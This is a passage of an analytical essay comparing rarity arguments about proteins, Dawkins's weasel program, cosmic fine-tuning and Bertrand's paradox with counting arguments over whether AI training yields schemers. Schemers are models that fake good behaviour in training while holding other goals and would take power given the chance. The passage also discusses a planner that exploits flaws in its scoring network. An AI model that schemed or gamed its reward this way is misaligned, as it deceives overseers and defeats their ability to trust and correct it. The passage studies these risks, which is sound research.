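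Brem (2001) reports in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* that after eight rounds of selection and copying, 6.2 percent of the proteins in the pool bound to ATP. Keefe and Szostak then introduced mutations and selected further, which raised the share to 34 percent. They found four new kinds of ATP-binding protein, apparently unrelated to one another or to any known biological protein, and estimated that about 1 random sequence in 10¹¹ has a given function. Their library contained working proteins even though it covered almost none of the roughly 10¹⁰⁴ possible sequences of 80 amino acids.

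Brem points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to bind ATP, so 10¹¹ random proteins might not contain one that binds ATP on its own. The best protein from the later rounds did bind ATP tightly without its RNA, and bound similar molecules at least a thousand times more weakly. But according to *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*, it needs high concentrations of the molecule it binds to stay folded and dissolved, unlike many natural proteins.

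The Panda's Thumb also cites two earlier experiments that, like Axe's, changed a natural protein and counted the variants that still worked. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10³⁹, even though the proteins were nearly the same length.

| Protein or function | Length in amino acids | Estimated share of sequences that work | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding ATP | 80 | 1 in 10¹¹ | Search of random sequences |
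| Chorismate mutase, an enzyme | 93 | 1 in 10²⁴ | Changes to a natural protein |
| Lambda repressor, a protein that turns genes off | 92 | 1 in 10⁶³ | Changes to a natural protein |
| Axe's part of a penicillin-resistance enzyme | 153 | 1 in 10⁷⁷ | Changes to a weakened protein, with an allowance for other shapes |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers required proteins to do different things. Miller (2025), who also works at the Biologic Institute, defends the low estimates on this ground in *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins*. He argues that binding a molecule is easy, and that no random library has ever produced a protein as precise as a true enzyme. For the full-length version of Axe's enzyme, which has 263 amino acids, he calculates that at most 1 sequence in 10¹¹⁹ works, even on cautious assumptions. He estimates that about 10³⁸ gene variants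 could have existed in the history of life. On these numbers, blind search would easily find a protein that binds ATP but would never find the enzyme.

### Why rare sequences can still be within reach

Mutations are random, but evolution isn't a blind search. Whether a mutation spreads depends on its effect on survival and reproduction, and later mutations add to those that have already spread. Gyges compares creationists who ignore this to someone who thinks nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long.

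Small steps help only if the intermediate stages work, so the reply also depends on working sequences being close to one another. Miller's own data show that they are clustered. His enzyme has 263 positions, each of which could hold any of 19 other amino acids, so it has 4,997 neighbours that differ from it by one amino acid. He estimates that about a third of changes leave the enzyme working, even after it has accumulated several, which gives roughly 1,700 working neighbours. If 1 sequence in 10¹¹⁹ worked and these were spread evenly, the expected number of working neighbours would be about 5 × 10⁻¹¹⁶, and a protein could not change at all without losing its function.

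The working sequences are therefore heavily clustered, and their overall rarity is almost no guide to how hard it is to get from one to the next. Gyges gives the example of the proteins in the eye that respond to red and green light, which are about 96 percent similar. It takes only a modest number of changes to make the green one from the red one, though making it from nothing would be very improbable.

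It is harder to show that a path of working sequences connects two proteins with very different functions. Miller thinks that many protein origins need such a path, and he is right that a cluster of working sequences around one enzyme doesn't guarantee one. But he concedes that natural selection could keep an evolving protein on such a path, so that it would need to explore only a tiny part of the space of possible sequences. The dispute is therefore about whether such paths exist, and counting all possible sequences cannot settle that.

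### Dawkins's 28-letter phrase

The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the power of small steps in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters including spaces, and 26 letters and a space can form 27²⁸ strings of that length, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. A computer that typed a billion random strings a second would need about 4 × 10²³ years on average to produce the line.

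Dawkins's program instead begins with one random string and copies it many times, with occasional errors. It compares each copy with the target phrase, keeps the closest one and copies that. Dawkins reported reaching the phrase in 43 generations on his first run. The number depends on the settings. For example, with 100 copies per generation and a 5 percent chance of error at each letter, the program needs fewer than 100 generations on average, and so tries fewer than 10,000 strings.

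The program is fast because a string with one more correct letter always scores higher, so the search can find the 28 letters one at a time instead of all at once. If only the complete phrase earned credit, every other string would score zero and selection could not favor the closer ones. The search would again take something like 10⁴⁰ attempts.

Dawkins acknowledged that the example is misleading about evolution, which has no distant target. It fits AI training better in this respect, because developers choose a score in advance.

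### Gyges's comparison with AI

Gyges uses both replies against the claim that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Developers choose what to reward, and their choices usually reflect human data and human concerns, so training is not a random draw. Developers also begin with human data and existing systems and generally move away from these in small steps, rather than searching the whole space of possible minds. An untrained network with random weights produces only noise, so the vast majority of possible networks are irrelevant to what anyone will build.

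Gyges adds that it would be hard to make a capable system without teaching it a great deal about human values, since one would have to start by removing all language from its training data. Gyges acknowledges that a system trained only on pure mathematics might pick up little of human values, and that some values that concern humans are bad for them. Gyges concludes that disaster is possible but not inevitable.

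This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI developers pick minds at random, but it is less clear that Gyges's opponents think so. The main evidence that they do is a 2013 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function (a formal description of what it wants) would do nothing humans value. There he describes what would follow from a random draw, without claiming that training is one. Gyges also quotes later statements that alignment is "vanishingly unlikely" however an AI is trained, and infers that only a random draw could justify such confidence. But someone could reach the same conclusion by arguing that training rewards the wrong things.

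The reply from selection has even less force against Carlsmith's strict counting argument, which compares only models that already earn high reward. Opponents of evolution say that working proteins are too rare to find, but natural selection responds to whether a protein works. By contrast, if a schemer and a sincere model produce the same outputs in training, they earn the same reward, so selection for reward cannot favour the sincere one.

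The clustering of working proteins doesn't necessarily help either. A protein can change a great deal over time because it can move between neighbouring sequences without losing its function. If sincere models and schemers are also neighbours, a network could move from one to the other during training without losing reward. Whether this is reassuring depends on where the network starts and what pushes it.

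### When only 20 letters count

A small change to Dawkins's program shows what happens to features that selection does not act on. Suppose the program scores only the first 20 characters, which spell METHINKS IT IS LIKE with a space at the end. The last eight, A WEASEL, no longer affect which copy wins. There are 27⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹¹, ways to fill those eight places, and all of them allow a perfect score. If they were all equally likely, the probability of A WEASEL would be 1 in 2.8 × 10¹¹. The strict counting argument has the same structure, where the first 20 characters correspond to good performance and the last eight to the goal behind it.

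Whether this probability is correct depends partly on the starting string. Suppose the string already ends in A WEASEL and has a few mistakes in its first 20 characters. Each character has a 1 percent chance of being miscopied in each generation, and an error is equally likely to produce any of the other 26 symbols. With 10,000 copies per generation, ten generations are more than enough to correct the mistakes. Each of the last eight characters then still has about a 90 percent chance of being unchanged, so the string has about a 45 percent chance of still ending in A WEASEL. After 1,000 generations, the starting string hardly matters, and the probability has fallen to very nearly 1 in 2.8 × 10¹¹.

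Even after a long run, all endings are equally likely only if the errors are symmetric, meaning that for any two symbols, the first is as likely to change into the second as the second is to change into the first. If half of all errors produce an E, whichever symbol they affect, then after a long run each of the last eight places has a 1 in 2 chance of holding an E. The probability of eight Es in a row is then 1 in 256, although this is only one of 2.8 × 10¹¹ possible endings.

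Scored and unscored letters could also change together. Suppose every error that changes the first letter also puts the new symbol in the twenty-first place. If the first letter starts out wrong, the program will eventually correct it to M, and the twenty-first place will become M in the same step, although nothing rewards an M there. Such links are probably normal in a neural network, because the same weights produce its behaviour in many different situations. They may also partly explain why networks usually do well on new examples instead of overfitting.

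When developers start to adjust a language model with reward, it has already learned to predict human text, so it is much more like the string that already ends in A WEASEL than like a random string. This supports Gyges, at least where the reward training is short, because features that the reward doesn't affect will then mostly stay as they were before it. However, human text includes plenty of deceit and ambition, so those features need not be good.

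Longer training on the results of a model's actions gives unrewarded features more time to change, which is consistent with Turner's distinction between lightly adjusted text predictors and systems trained to act autonomously. But longer training doesn't by itself make an even spread over goals more plausible. SGD adjusts a model to improve its score, so unrewarded features change largely as a side effect of improving something else. Nobody has shown that these side effects are symmetric between goals. They might favour sincere models or schemers, and counting the goals of each kind doesn't show which.

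A schemer and a sincere model may also earn different rewards. If the extra reasoning that Carlsmith mentions makes a schemer's work even slightly worse, training can act on the difference. If one type in a population leaves 1 percent fewer copies than another in each generation, its numbers relative to the other fall by a factor of more than 20,000 in 1,000 generations. SGD doesn't work on a population of copies, so this number doesn't carry over, but small disadvantages can still matter in a long process. A schemer could also earn more reward than a sincere model by exploiting scoring mistakes that the sincere model would leave alone.

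### Fodor's frog

The 20-letter example treats a goal as a definite part of a model, like the last eight letters of a string. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism and reject it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They use an argument about frogs by the philosopher Jerry Fodor to illustrate what they see as the view's absurd consequences.

Frogs snap at flies. In their natural surroundings small black dots are quite often flies, so a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies. Fodor argued that natural selection therefore cannot favour one kind of frog over the other. But he assumed there must be a fact about which target the frog is aiming at, and concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection. One can always invent another target that would have served the frog equally well, however varied its surroundings.

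According to Belrose and Pope, the philosopher Alex Rosenberg replied that Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog has a goal with perfectly precise content. On this view, to say that a frog aims at flies is to summarize how it behaves, and the summary can be vague where the behaviour fits both "flies" and "black dots". Natural selection only has to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet, not one with exactly the right inner target. Belrose and Pope call this view goal reductionism and apply it to AI.

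Rosenberg's answer is convincing if two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation, because then it makes no difference which goal the frog has. But catching flies and catching black dots are goals that would lead to different behaviour in some situations. If someone put the frog in a tank and flicked black pellets past it, there is a fact about whether it would snap at them, even though selection among wild frogs may never have tested this.

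A schemer and a sincere model would likewise behave differently if they had a real opportunity to take power. One can describe this difference without referring to a precise inner goal. Belrose and Pope accept that a change of goal must change behaviour in some possible scenario. Their standard is good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to encounter, and good behaviour in training alone doesn't meet it. The standard would therefore exclude schemers, but only if it covers situations that arise after training.

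They do have a positive account of what happens in new situations. They think training makes a network imitate patterns in its data, so one can predict its goals from the goals the data illustrate. This fits the network that starts from human text. They admit, though, that the data may illustrate conflicting goals. Scheming would matter most in unfamiliar situations and in systems that act over long periods, and they also consider it an open question which patterns will dominate there.

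Goal reductionism is a stronger objection to the count itself. If goals are summaries of behaviour, training doesn't choose from a list that has paperclips, staples and helpfulness as separate entries. A count would have to cover patterns of behaviour or weight settings instead, which brings back the difficulty that Turner raised. Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. In their example of a hospital planner, a language model suggests surgical plans and a second network picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If there are very many suggestions, they expect the planner to choose odd plans that exploit flaws in the second network, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery, although that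 would also prevent lawsuits.

The example is a good reason not to conclude that a system is a single-minded agent just because it has an internal score. It is weaker evidence about schemers, because the second network only recognizes features of past plans and doesn't understand its own situation, whereas the models in Carlsmith's argument do and might pursue an objective in ways the hospital planner never could.

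## The cosmic fine-tuning argument and the normalizability problem

The fraction of 153-amino-acid chains that form working proteins is hard to estimate, but it is well defined because the number of possible sequences is finite. A physical constant might be able to take any value in an infinite range, and an AI system may have infinitely many possible goals. In those cases, it is unclear whether there is any fraction to estimate.

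### A range with no upper limit

The ratio of an electron's mass to a proton's is about 1/1,836, or 5.446 × 10⁻⁴. According to Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, elements as complex as carbon would not be stable if this ratio were more than a few percent higher or lower. If "a few" means three, carbon-based life needs a ratio between about 5.28 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.61 × 10⁻⁴, a range 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ wide.

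The probability that the mass ratio would have a suitable value depends on which values were possible. If it could have been anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the probability is about 1 in 30,000. If the range was 0 to 1,000 instead, the probability is about 1 in 30 million. But a ratio of masses can mathematically take any positive value, so both upper limits are arbitrary.

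Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup argued in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2001) that if a constant K can take any positive value, no probability distribution can make all intervals of equal length equally probable.

1. Let p be the probability that K lies between 0 and 1. Then p is also the probability that K lies between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, and so on.
2. These stretches do not overlap, and together they cover all the positive numbers. By countable additivity, an axiom of standard probability theory, the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive outcomes is the sum of their probabilities. The probability that K has some positive value is therefore p + p + p + …
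3. If p is zero, this sum is zero. If p is greater than zero, the sum is infinite. But K certainly has some positive value, so the sum should be 1.

Length is still a valid measure of the possible values, but it is not normalizable, because its total is infinite and can't be scaled to 1. Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, stresses that learning more physics would not solve this problem, because the even spread that the fine-tuning argument needs is mathematically impossible.

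### Coarse tuning

A defender of the argument might try to get around the proof by spreading the probability evenly between 0 and some limit L, then letting L grow. In Pruss's example, life requires K to lie between 8.0 and 20.2. The probability of this is 12.2/L, which is 1.22 percent if L is 1,000 and about 0.001 percent if L is a million. The probability approaches zero as L grows without bound, which seems to support the claim that life is improbable by chance.

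This result does not depend on how narrow the range is. Suppose that life required K to lie between one ten-billionth and ten billion. The probability of this range also approaches zero as L grows, although nobody would think K had to be finely tuned to fall within it. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup concluded that if fine tuning is evidence for a designer, then this "coarse tuning" is equally good evidence, which they considered absurd. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015) makes the same point, that on an infinite range one cannot even express mathematically the difference between a tiny life-permitting band and an enormous one.

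Colyvan and colleagues reached many of the same conclusions independently. They also argue that if the probability of a life-permitting universe is zero, Bayes' rule stops working and no hypothesis can raise that probability.

This last point confuses the probability of life by chance with the overall probability of life, which includes the possibility of a designer. Suppose again that design has a prior probability of 1 percent and would produce life half the time. If the probability of life by chance is zero, the overall probability of life is 0.5 percent, all of it due to design. Bayes' rule still works, and it makes a designer certain. A zero therefore makes the argument much too strong, because a designer would be certain even if the prior probability of design were one in a trillion or the tuning were coarse.

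Colyvan and colleagues consider whether their own objection proves too much. Finding "made by God" carved on every planet would surely be evidence for God, even if a similar calculation gave the carvings a probability of zero. They answer that whoever introduces probabilities into the argument has to make them work. They accept that a design argument could succeed if physics supplied both a finite range and a distribution over it.

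### Pruss's defence of coarse tuning

Pruss accepts that the fine and coarse tuning arguments either both succeed or both fail, and concludes that coarse tuning is evidence for a designer. He asks us to imagine learning that a large bomb will go off tomorrow somewhere in an infinite universe, with no place more likely than any other. By the proof above, no standard probability describes this situation, yet it would be silly to worry that the bomb will go off nearby. Pruss estimates that the explosion is more than 10⁴⁴ times as likely to be in the Andromeda Galaxy as within a thousand miles of Earth, and considering the rest of the universe makes a nearby explosion even less likely.

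The same reasoning applies to K. If K had to be below 1,000, the probability that it lies between 8.0 and 20.2 would be 1.22 percent. Removing the limit only adds possible values outside that range, so it should make a value inside the range less likely. This is true of any finite range, however wide. It would then be a mistake not to be amazed at coarse tuning, like failing to see how big infinity is.

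To make this rigorous, Pruss gives up countable additivity, the axiom that probabilities add up over an infinite list of mutually exclusive outcomes. He keeps finite additivity, which requires this only for finite lists. He can then consistently give every finite stretch a probability of zero and the whole range a probability of 1. He also gives a reason to distrust countable additivity. If a number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each exact value has probability zero, although some value is certain to occur. Probabilities therefore don't add up over all the points of an interval, which are too numerous to list. Pruss thinks that any intuition in favour of adding over infinite lists would also favour adding over these points, where we already know it is wrong.

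Pruss thinks we have a better reason to keep finite additivity, since a person who violates it can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a similar argument supports countable additivity. Someone who is sure that K doesn't lie between 0 and 1 should be willing to give away a ticket that pays a dollar if it does, and likewise for every other stretch of length 1. After giving away one ticket for each stretch, this person is certain to lose a dollar. Pruss could reply that nobody can make infinitely many bets, and it is reasonable to disagree about how much this matters.

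Other consequences are harder to accept. Suppose that two independent constants both have an even spread over the positive numbers. A physicist who measures either one must become certain that the other is larger, since only a finite range lies below the measured value. The physicist would know before measuring either constant that this would happen.

Spreading probability evenly over an infinite range would also make life irrelevant to the argument. Before measuring the constant K, a physicist would have to be certain that it exceeds any given number, such as 10¹⁰⁰. A measured value of 12.4 would then refute the chance hypothesis even if K had no effect on life. Pruss is really defending an argument from the fact that constants aren't gigantic.

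Pruss discusses a bet in which a player stakes $10,000 that K is greater than 10¹⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ and wins one dollar if it is. Pruss thinks this is a good bet, though he admits that few people would take it. He suggests that they may dislike risk. If they instead have good reason to think that K might well be smaller, he says, they can give a finite range a probability above zero, and the normalizability objection no longer applies. This is true, but then they are no longer spreading probability evenly over the possible values of K. They would have to decide how much probability to give to values below 10¹⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ and how to distribute it there, and ignorance gives them no basis for deciding.

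The McGrews stood by their objection in *On the Rational Reconstruction of the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2005), a reply to Pruss and Robin Collins, another defender of fine-tuning. Timothy McGrew had already raised several points with Pruss in discussion, including one about infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If each stretch of length 1 had an infinitesimal probability i, narrow ranges would be less probable than wide ones, which would solve the coarse-tuning problem. But dividing the line into stretches of length 1 would give a total of i + i + i + …, and dividing it into stretches of length 2 would give 2i + 2i + 2i + …, so the total would be twice itself. Pruss agrees that this approach fails if one keeps countable additivity.

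McGrew also warned that important theorems of statistics depend on countable additivity. Pruss replied that some of them have versions that don't need it, and he proves such a version of an estimate of how quickly the sum of many independent quantities approaches a bell curve. This answers part of the worry, but dropping an axiom to save one argument is still a large concession when the argument can use a finite range instead.

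### Finite ranges from knowledge and from physics

Collins compares the life-permitting values only with values for which we can tell whether life would be possible. Those values span a finite range, so a uniform probability distribution over it can be normalized, and a narrow life-permitting range is less probable than a wide one.

A drawback of Collins's method is that its answer depends on how much physics people know. If physicists could assess mass ratios up to 1 and found no life outside the known range, the probability would be 1 in 30,000. If a better theory let them assess ratios up to 1,000 and they again found no more life, the probability would fall to 1 in 30 million, and the evidence for a designer would become a thousand times stronger. Learning that more possible universes are lifeless should perhaps strengthen the evidence somewhat, but before the better theory, Collins's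 method treated ratios above 1 as though they were impossible.

In *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* (2017), the cosmologist Luke Barnes argues for taking the limits from the laws of physics instead, and spreading probability evenly over the resulting finite range. For the mass of a particle, a natural upper limit is the Planck mass, about 2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms, where physicists expect their current theories to fail because they leave out quantum effects on gravity. The electron's mass is about 4 × 10⁻²³ of that. If we hold the proton's mass fixed, the few percent of leeway that carbon allows is then about 1 part in 4 × 10²³ of the possible range. In *A Reasonable Little Question* (2019), Barnes combined several constants and put the probability of a life-permitting universe by chance at about 1 in 10¹³⁶.

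Colyvan and colleagues had considered limits of this kind and raised two main objections. If a deity could have chosen different laws, it is arbitrary to consider only the values that our laws allow. And a finite range doesn't justify spreading probability evenly over it. They argue that if nobody knows how the probability is distributed, the fact that the constants permit life is at least as good a reason to think the probability is concentrated on life-permitting values as to believe in a designer.

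Barnes calls the worry about infinite ranges legitimate but denies that it is specific to fine-tuning. To test a theory that contains an unknown constant, a Bayesian has to average the probability of the data over the constant's possible values, which requires a distribution that adds up to 1. If physics can't supply one, Barnes says, Bayesians can't test such theories, which is a bigger problem than fine-tuning.

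This is a good reply to anyone who accepts Bayesian tests of physical theories but rejects every finite range as arbitrary. However, an arbitrary range often matters less in ordinary science. If two rival theories contain the same constant with the same range, doubling the range halves the probability of the data under both, so the comparison between them stays the same. In the fine-tuning argument, doubling the range halves the probability of life under chance but not under design, so the choice of range affects the comparison. The same is true when scientists compare a theory that has an extra constant with one that doesn't.

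Barnes's figure is so small that moderate errors in the range hardly matter. If his combined range were too large by a factor of 10³⁶, the probability would still be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The assumption that the probability is spread evenly is less secure, partly because it depends on which variable is used. Physics might also narrow the range much further. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* raises the possibility that the known laws are mathematically consistent only for certain values of the constants, in which case the constants might not have been able to differ at all. By contrast, *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025) holds that consistency leaves a huge but finite range, although the limits become much harder to find if the laws could also have been different. It concludes that nobody can yet calculate definitively how improbable fine-tuning is.

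### Maximum entropy

*Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (2021) criticizes Barnes and Collins for simply assuming the finite ranges that McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup had questioned. It instead uses the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the most spread-out, or highest-entropy, probability distribution that fits one's assumptions.

If the only assumption is that a positive constant has some average value μ, the most spread-out distribution is an exponential curve. It gives a value k the density (1/μ)e^(−k/μ), which is highest near zero. The constant can be arbitrarily large, but the total probability is still 1. Since nobody knows μ, choosing the μ that makes life most probable gives an upper bound on that probability. For a narrow life-permitting range of width w around k, the best choice is μ = k, and the bound is about 0.37 × w/k.

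This solves the coarse-tuning problem. For Pruss's range from 8.0 to 20.2, the bound is about 33 percent, and for the range from one ten-billionth to ten billion it is practically 100 percent. Changing the units makes no difference, because w and k change together. But for the electron-proton mass ratio, a range up to the Planck mass gave 1 in 4 × 10²³, while this bound is about 2 percent, which would not surprise many people.

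The figure from Barnes's method is therefore low much more because the comparison range is large than because the life-permitting range is narrow. Maximum entropy has its own problem, since assuming that the constant has a finite average already makes extremely large values improbable. Without this assumption or a similar one, the most spread-out distribution would be an even one over an infinite range, and no such distribution exists.

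### Two ways to list the same goals

*Counting arguments in AI safety* describes a "vast space of possible goals" in which those compatible with human survival occupy "only a tiny corner". If the space is infinite, this claim faces the coarse-tuning objection, because any finite number of safe goals would be a vanishing part of it, whether there were three or 10¹⁰⁰.

Carlsmith's strict counting argument compares the number of goals that lead to scheming with the number that don't, and both may be infinite. In his example, training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. Suppose every episode contains fewer than a million coins. A model could have the goal of collecting coins during the episode but stopping at 1,000,001, or at 1,000,002, and so on, and it would earn full reward with any of these goals. A model could also have the goal of making paperclips over all time but stopping at 1,000,001,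 or at 1,000,002, and so on. If scheming is a good strategy, it would earn full reward with any of these goals too.

There is one P for every C, so neither kind is more numerous. One might still hope to compare them by listing all the goals and working out what share of the list consists of schemers. But this share depends on the order:

| Place in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
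| First order | P₁ | P₂ | C₁ | P₃ | P₄ | C₂ | P₅ | P₆ | C₃ |
| Second order | C₁ | C₂ | P₁ | C₃ | C₄ | P₂ | C₅ | C₆ | P₃ |

If both lists continue in the same way, each contains every goal exactly once. Schemers make up two thirds of the first list and one third of the second. Listing 99 goals of one kind for each goal of the other would make the share 99 or 1 percent. Some orders give no fixed share. If we list one P, then 10 Cs, then 100 Ps, then 1,000 Cs and so on, the share of schemers keeps swinging between about 9 and 91 percent.

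This problem is worse for goals than for physical constants. The values of a constant have a natural order by size, which Pruss uses when he lets the upper limit grow, but goals have no such order. So even someone who followed Pruss in giving up countable additivity would have to choose how to order the goals before working out what share of them would lead to scheming.

The answer depends on what we count as a single goal. Counting goals separately when they differ only in where the model stops may seem unfair, but treating all the Cs as one goal and all the Ps as another is also a choice, and it makes the answer one half.

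The hazy counting argument has a related difficulty, although it doesn't specify a ratio. Carlsmith's example of an implausible schemer, a model that wants pay rises for the laboratory's staff, was meant to involve only one odd goal, but that goal also has endless variants, such as a rise of one dollar, two dollars or three. To say that there are many ways to scheme and few ways to want pay rises, one has to give the variants of the second goal less weight than those of the first. This is sensible, but it relies on a prior sense of which goals are plausible.

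### Finite memory

One repair is to count networks instead of goals. As Carlsmith notes, a network on a real computer has only finitely many weight settings. For example, a network with a billion weights stored in 16 bits each has 2¹⁶,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Because the number is finite, each setting can be given equal probability, and the share that produce schemers is well defined. This repair resembles Barnes's use of physical limits but has a firmer basis, because the computer's memory does limit the network, whereas the Planck mass may only mark where current theories stop applying.

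Giving each setting equal probability is still a choice, and the resulting probabilities depend on the number format. The standard 16-bit format for decimal numbers runs from −65,504 to 65,504, but it represents small numbers more finely than large ones. If each value is equally likely, a weight therefore has a nearly 50 percent chance of lying between −1 and 1. If probability is instead spread evenly across the range, the chance is about 0.0015 percent. Engineers chose the format for convenience, not to describe what training is likely to produce.

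However, developers draw a network's starting weights at random from a known distribution, usually one concentrated near zero. This distribution would add up to 1 even if the weights could be stored with infinite precision, and it describes something that actually happens. It is a better basis for a count than the number format, though it covers only the start of training. The normalizability problem therefore does not defeat counting arguments about AI, but nobody knows how much of the weight space consists of schemers, which is the practical problem Turner raised.

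### Description-length priors

Another repair keeps the infinite list of goals but gives them unequal probabilities. A description-length prior, for example, uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. It gives each program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger explains where these weights come from. Imagine a computer that reads a tape one bit at a time, where each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance that the tape starts with a particular n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ. Since no program is the beginning of another, a tape can start with at most one program, so the chances for all the programs add up to at most 1. For instance, if the programs are 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to exactly 1.

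The probabilities of infinitely many goals can now have a finite total, and the order of the goals no longer matters, because positive numbers with a finite sum add up to the same total in any order. But the goals are not equally probable. Belrose objected to Hubinger calling this "indifference over infinite bitstrings", since it builds in a strong preference for short programs. Hubinger answered that he assumes only that each new bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. Hubinger is describing the even distribution over bitstrings, while Belrose is describing the uneven distribution over programs that it produces. Predicting a model's goal requires the distribution over programs, so for that purpose Belrose is right that this is no longer indifference.

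A kind of counting still works. In the earlier example, the intended goal took 30 bits, while a schemer needed 10 bits of extra instructions and could have any goal. If it takes another 40 bits to specify a particular schemer goal, each one has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, about a million times less than the intended goal's 2⁻³⁰. But there are 2⁴⁰ such schemer goals, so together they have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, about a million times more than the intended goal. Here "more schemers" has a definite meaning that doesn't depend on how one lists them. The result still depends on the extra instructions being shorter than the intended goal, and Hubinger accepts that one could dispute this.

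The weighting also depends on the language. Suppose that in one language "gold coins in this episode" takes 1 bit and "paperclips over all time" takes 11, and that both kinds of goal then use the same code for the stopping number. Together, the coin goals (Cs) have 1,024 times the weight of the paperclip goals (Ps). In a second language that swaps the two codes, the Ps have 1,024 times the weight of the Cs. Both languages can describe every goal, and both give weights with a finite total.

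The usual defence of description-length priors is that the choice of language matters less as evidence comes in. Any program in one language can run in another with a translator, which adds a fixed number of bits. If the translator takes 100 bits, the weights in the two languages can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Enough data can overcome even a difference this large when rival programs predict different data. But schemers and non-schemers fit the training data equally well, so more data of the same kind does not reduce the effect of the choice of language.

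Hubinger recognizes that one must choose a language, and he suggests getting as close as possible to one whose short programs generalize well, because trained networks also generalize well. This rules out many languages, but it can't decide between the two above if they differ only in their codes for coins and paperclips, since they would give the same predictions about whether a network that learns addition will generalize. Evidence about generalization can therefore support using a simplicity prior without showing which goals are simple for a neural network.

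Belrose objects to the whole approach because she thinks deep learning does not meaningfully resemble a search over programs. She grants that a learner that actually used a description-length prior might well produce scheming, but she takes this as a reason not to model machine learning with such a prior.

### Whether the overfitting count is well defined

Hubinger brought up infinite tapes to criticize Belrose and Pope's overfitting parody. He said their analysis "does not yield any well-defined mathematical object at all". Belrose answered that she was counting functions directly, not programs, and asked whether he really thought the set of functions on a finite range of whole numbers was ill-defined.

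She is right on this point. The number of functions for four-digit addition is huge but finite, so they can all have equal probability, and the share that generalize is a definite number. The objection would be stronger for functions of continuous quantities, because there are infinitely many of them and it is much harder to say what spreading probability evenly over them would mean. It is also stronger against the strict counting argument for scheming, if that argument counts goals and the number of goals is infinite.

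Hubinger makes a different objection in later comments. He says that any mathematical description of neural networks should at least predict that they generalize, and that a count of functions does not. That is a good reason to reject the count as a model of training, but by giving it Hubinger concedes Belrose's point that a well-defined count can still give the wrong answer.

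## Random chords, the cube factory and the choice of variable

A finite range of possibilities has a definite total, so we can spread probability evenly over it. But we can often describe the same possibilities with different variables, and a spread that is even over one variable may be uneven over another. Critics of the fine-tuning argument and critics of counting arguments about AI object that the choice of variable is arbitrary and that the resulting probabilities depend on it.

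### Bertrand's chord

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, sets out three answers, each of which applies the principle of indifference to a different variable:

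1. Start the chord at a corner of the triangle and make every direction equally likely. The chord is longer than a side if it passes between the other two corners, which is true of a third of the directions. The probability is 1/3.
2. Make every distance between the chord and the centre equally likely, from zero up to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if this distance is less than half the radius. The probability is 1/2.
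3. Make every point inside the circle equally likely to be the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint lies in a central circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

The three methods can pick the same chords but differ in how often they pick ones near the centre. If the radius is 1, the probability that a chord passes within a distance x of the centre is (2/π) arcsin x when directions are equally likely, x when distances are, and x² when midpoints are. For x = 1/2, these are the three answers above. For x = 1/10, they are about 6.4, 10 and 1 percent, so the methods can disagree by a larger factor about rarer outcomes.

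### Cubes and constants

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen invented a simpler version. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, describes a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 centimetres, and asks how likely the next cube is to have a side shorter than 1 centimetre. If all side lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But the cubes have volumes between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a 1-centimetre side has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, so if all volumes are equally likely, the answer is 1/8. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, uses the area of a face instead, which gives 1/4.

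The same thing happens with physical constants. Suppose a constant must lie between 1 and 1,000,000, and life requires a value between 1 and 10. If every value is equally likely, the probability of life is about 9 in a million. But one could also spread the probability evenly over the constant's logarithm, so that each factor of ten is equally likely. The range contains six factors of ten, and only the first permits life, so the probability is 1 in 6.

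Neither choice is obviously wrong. An even spread over values puts 90 percent of the probability between 100,000 and 1,000,000, which is a strong assumption if we know nothing about the constant. An even spread over logarithms may suit someone who doesn't know the constant's order of magnitude, but it gives the range from 1 to 10 the same probability as the range from 100,000 to 1,000,000, which is 100,000 times longer.

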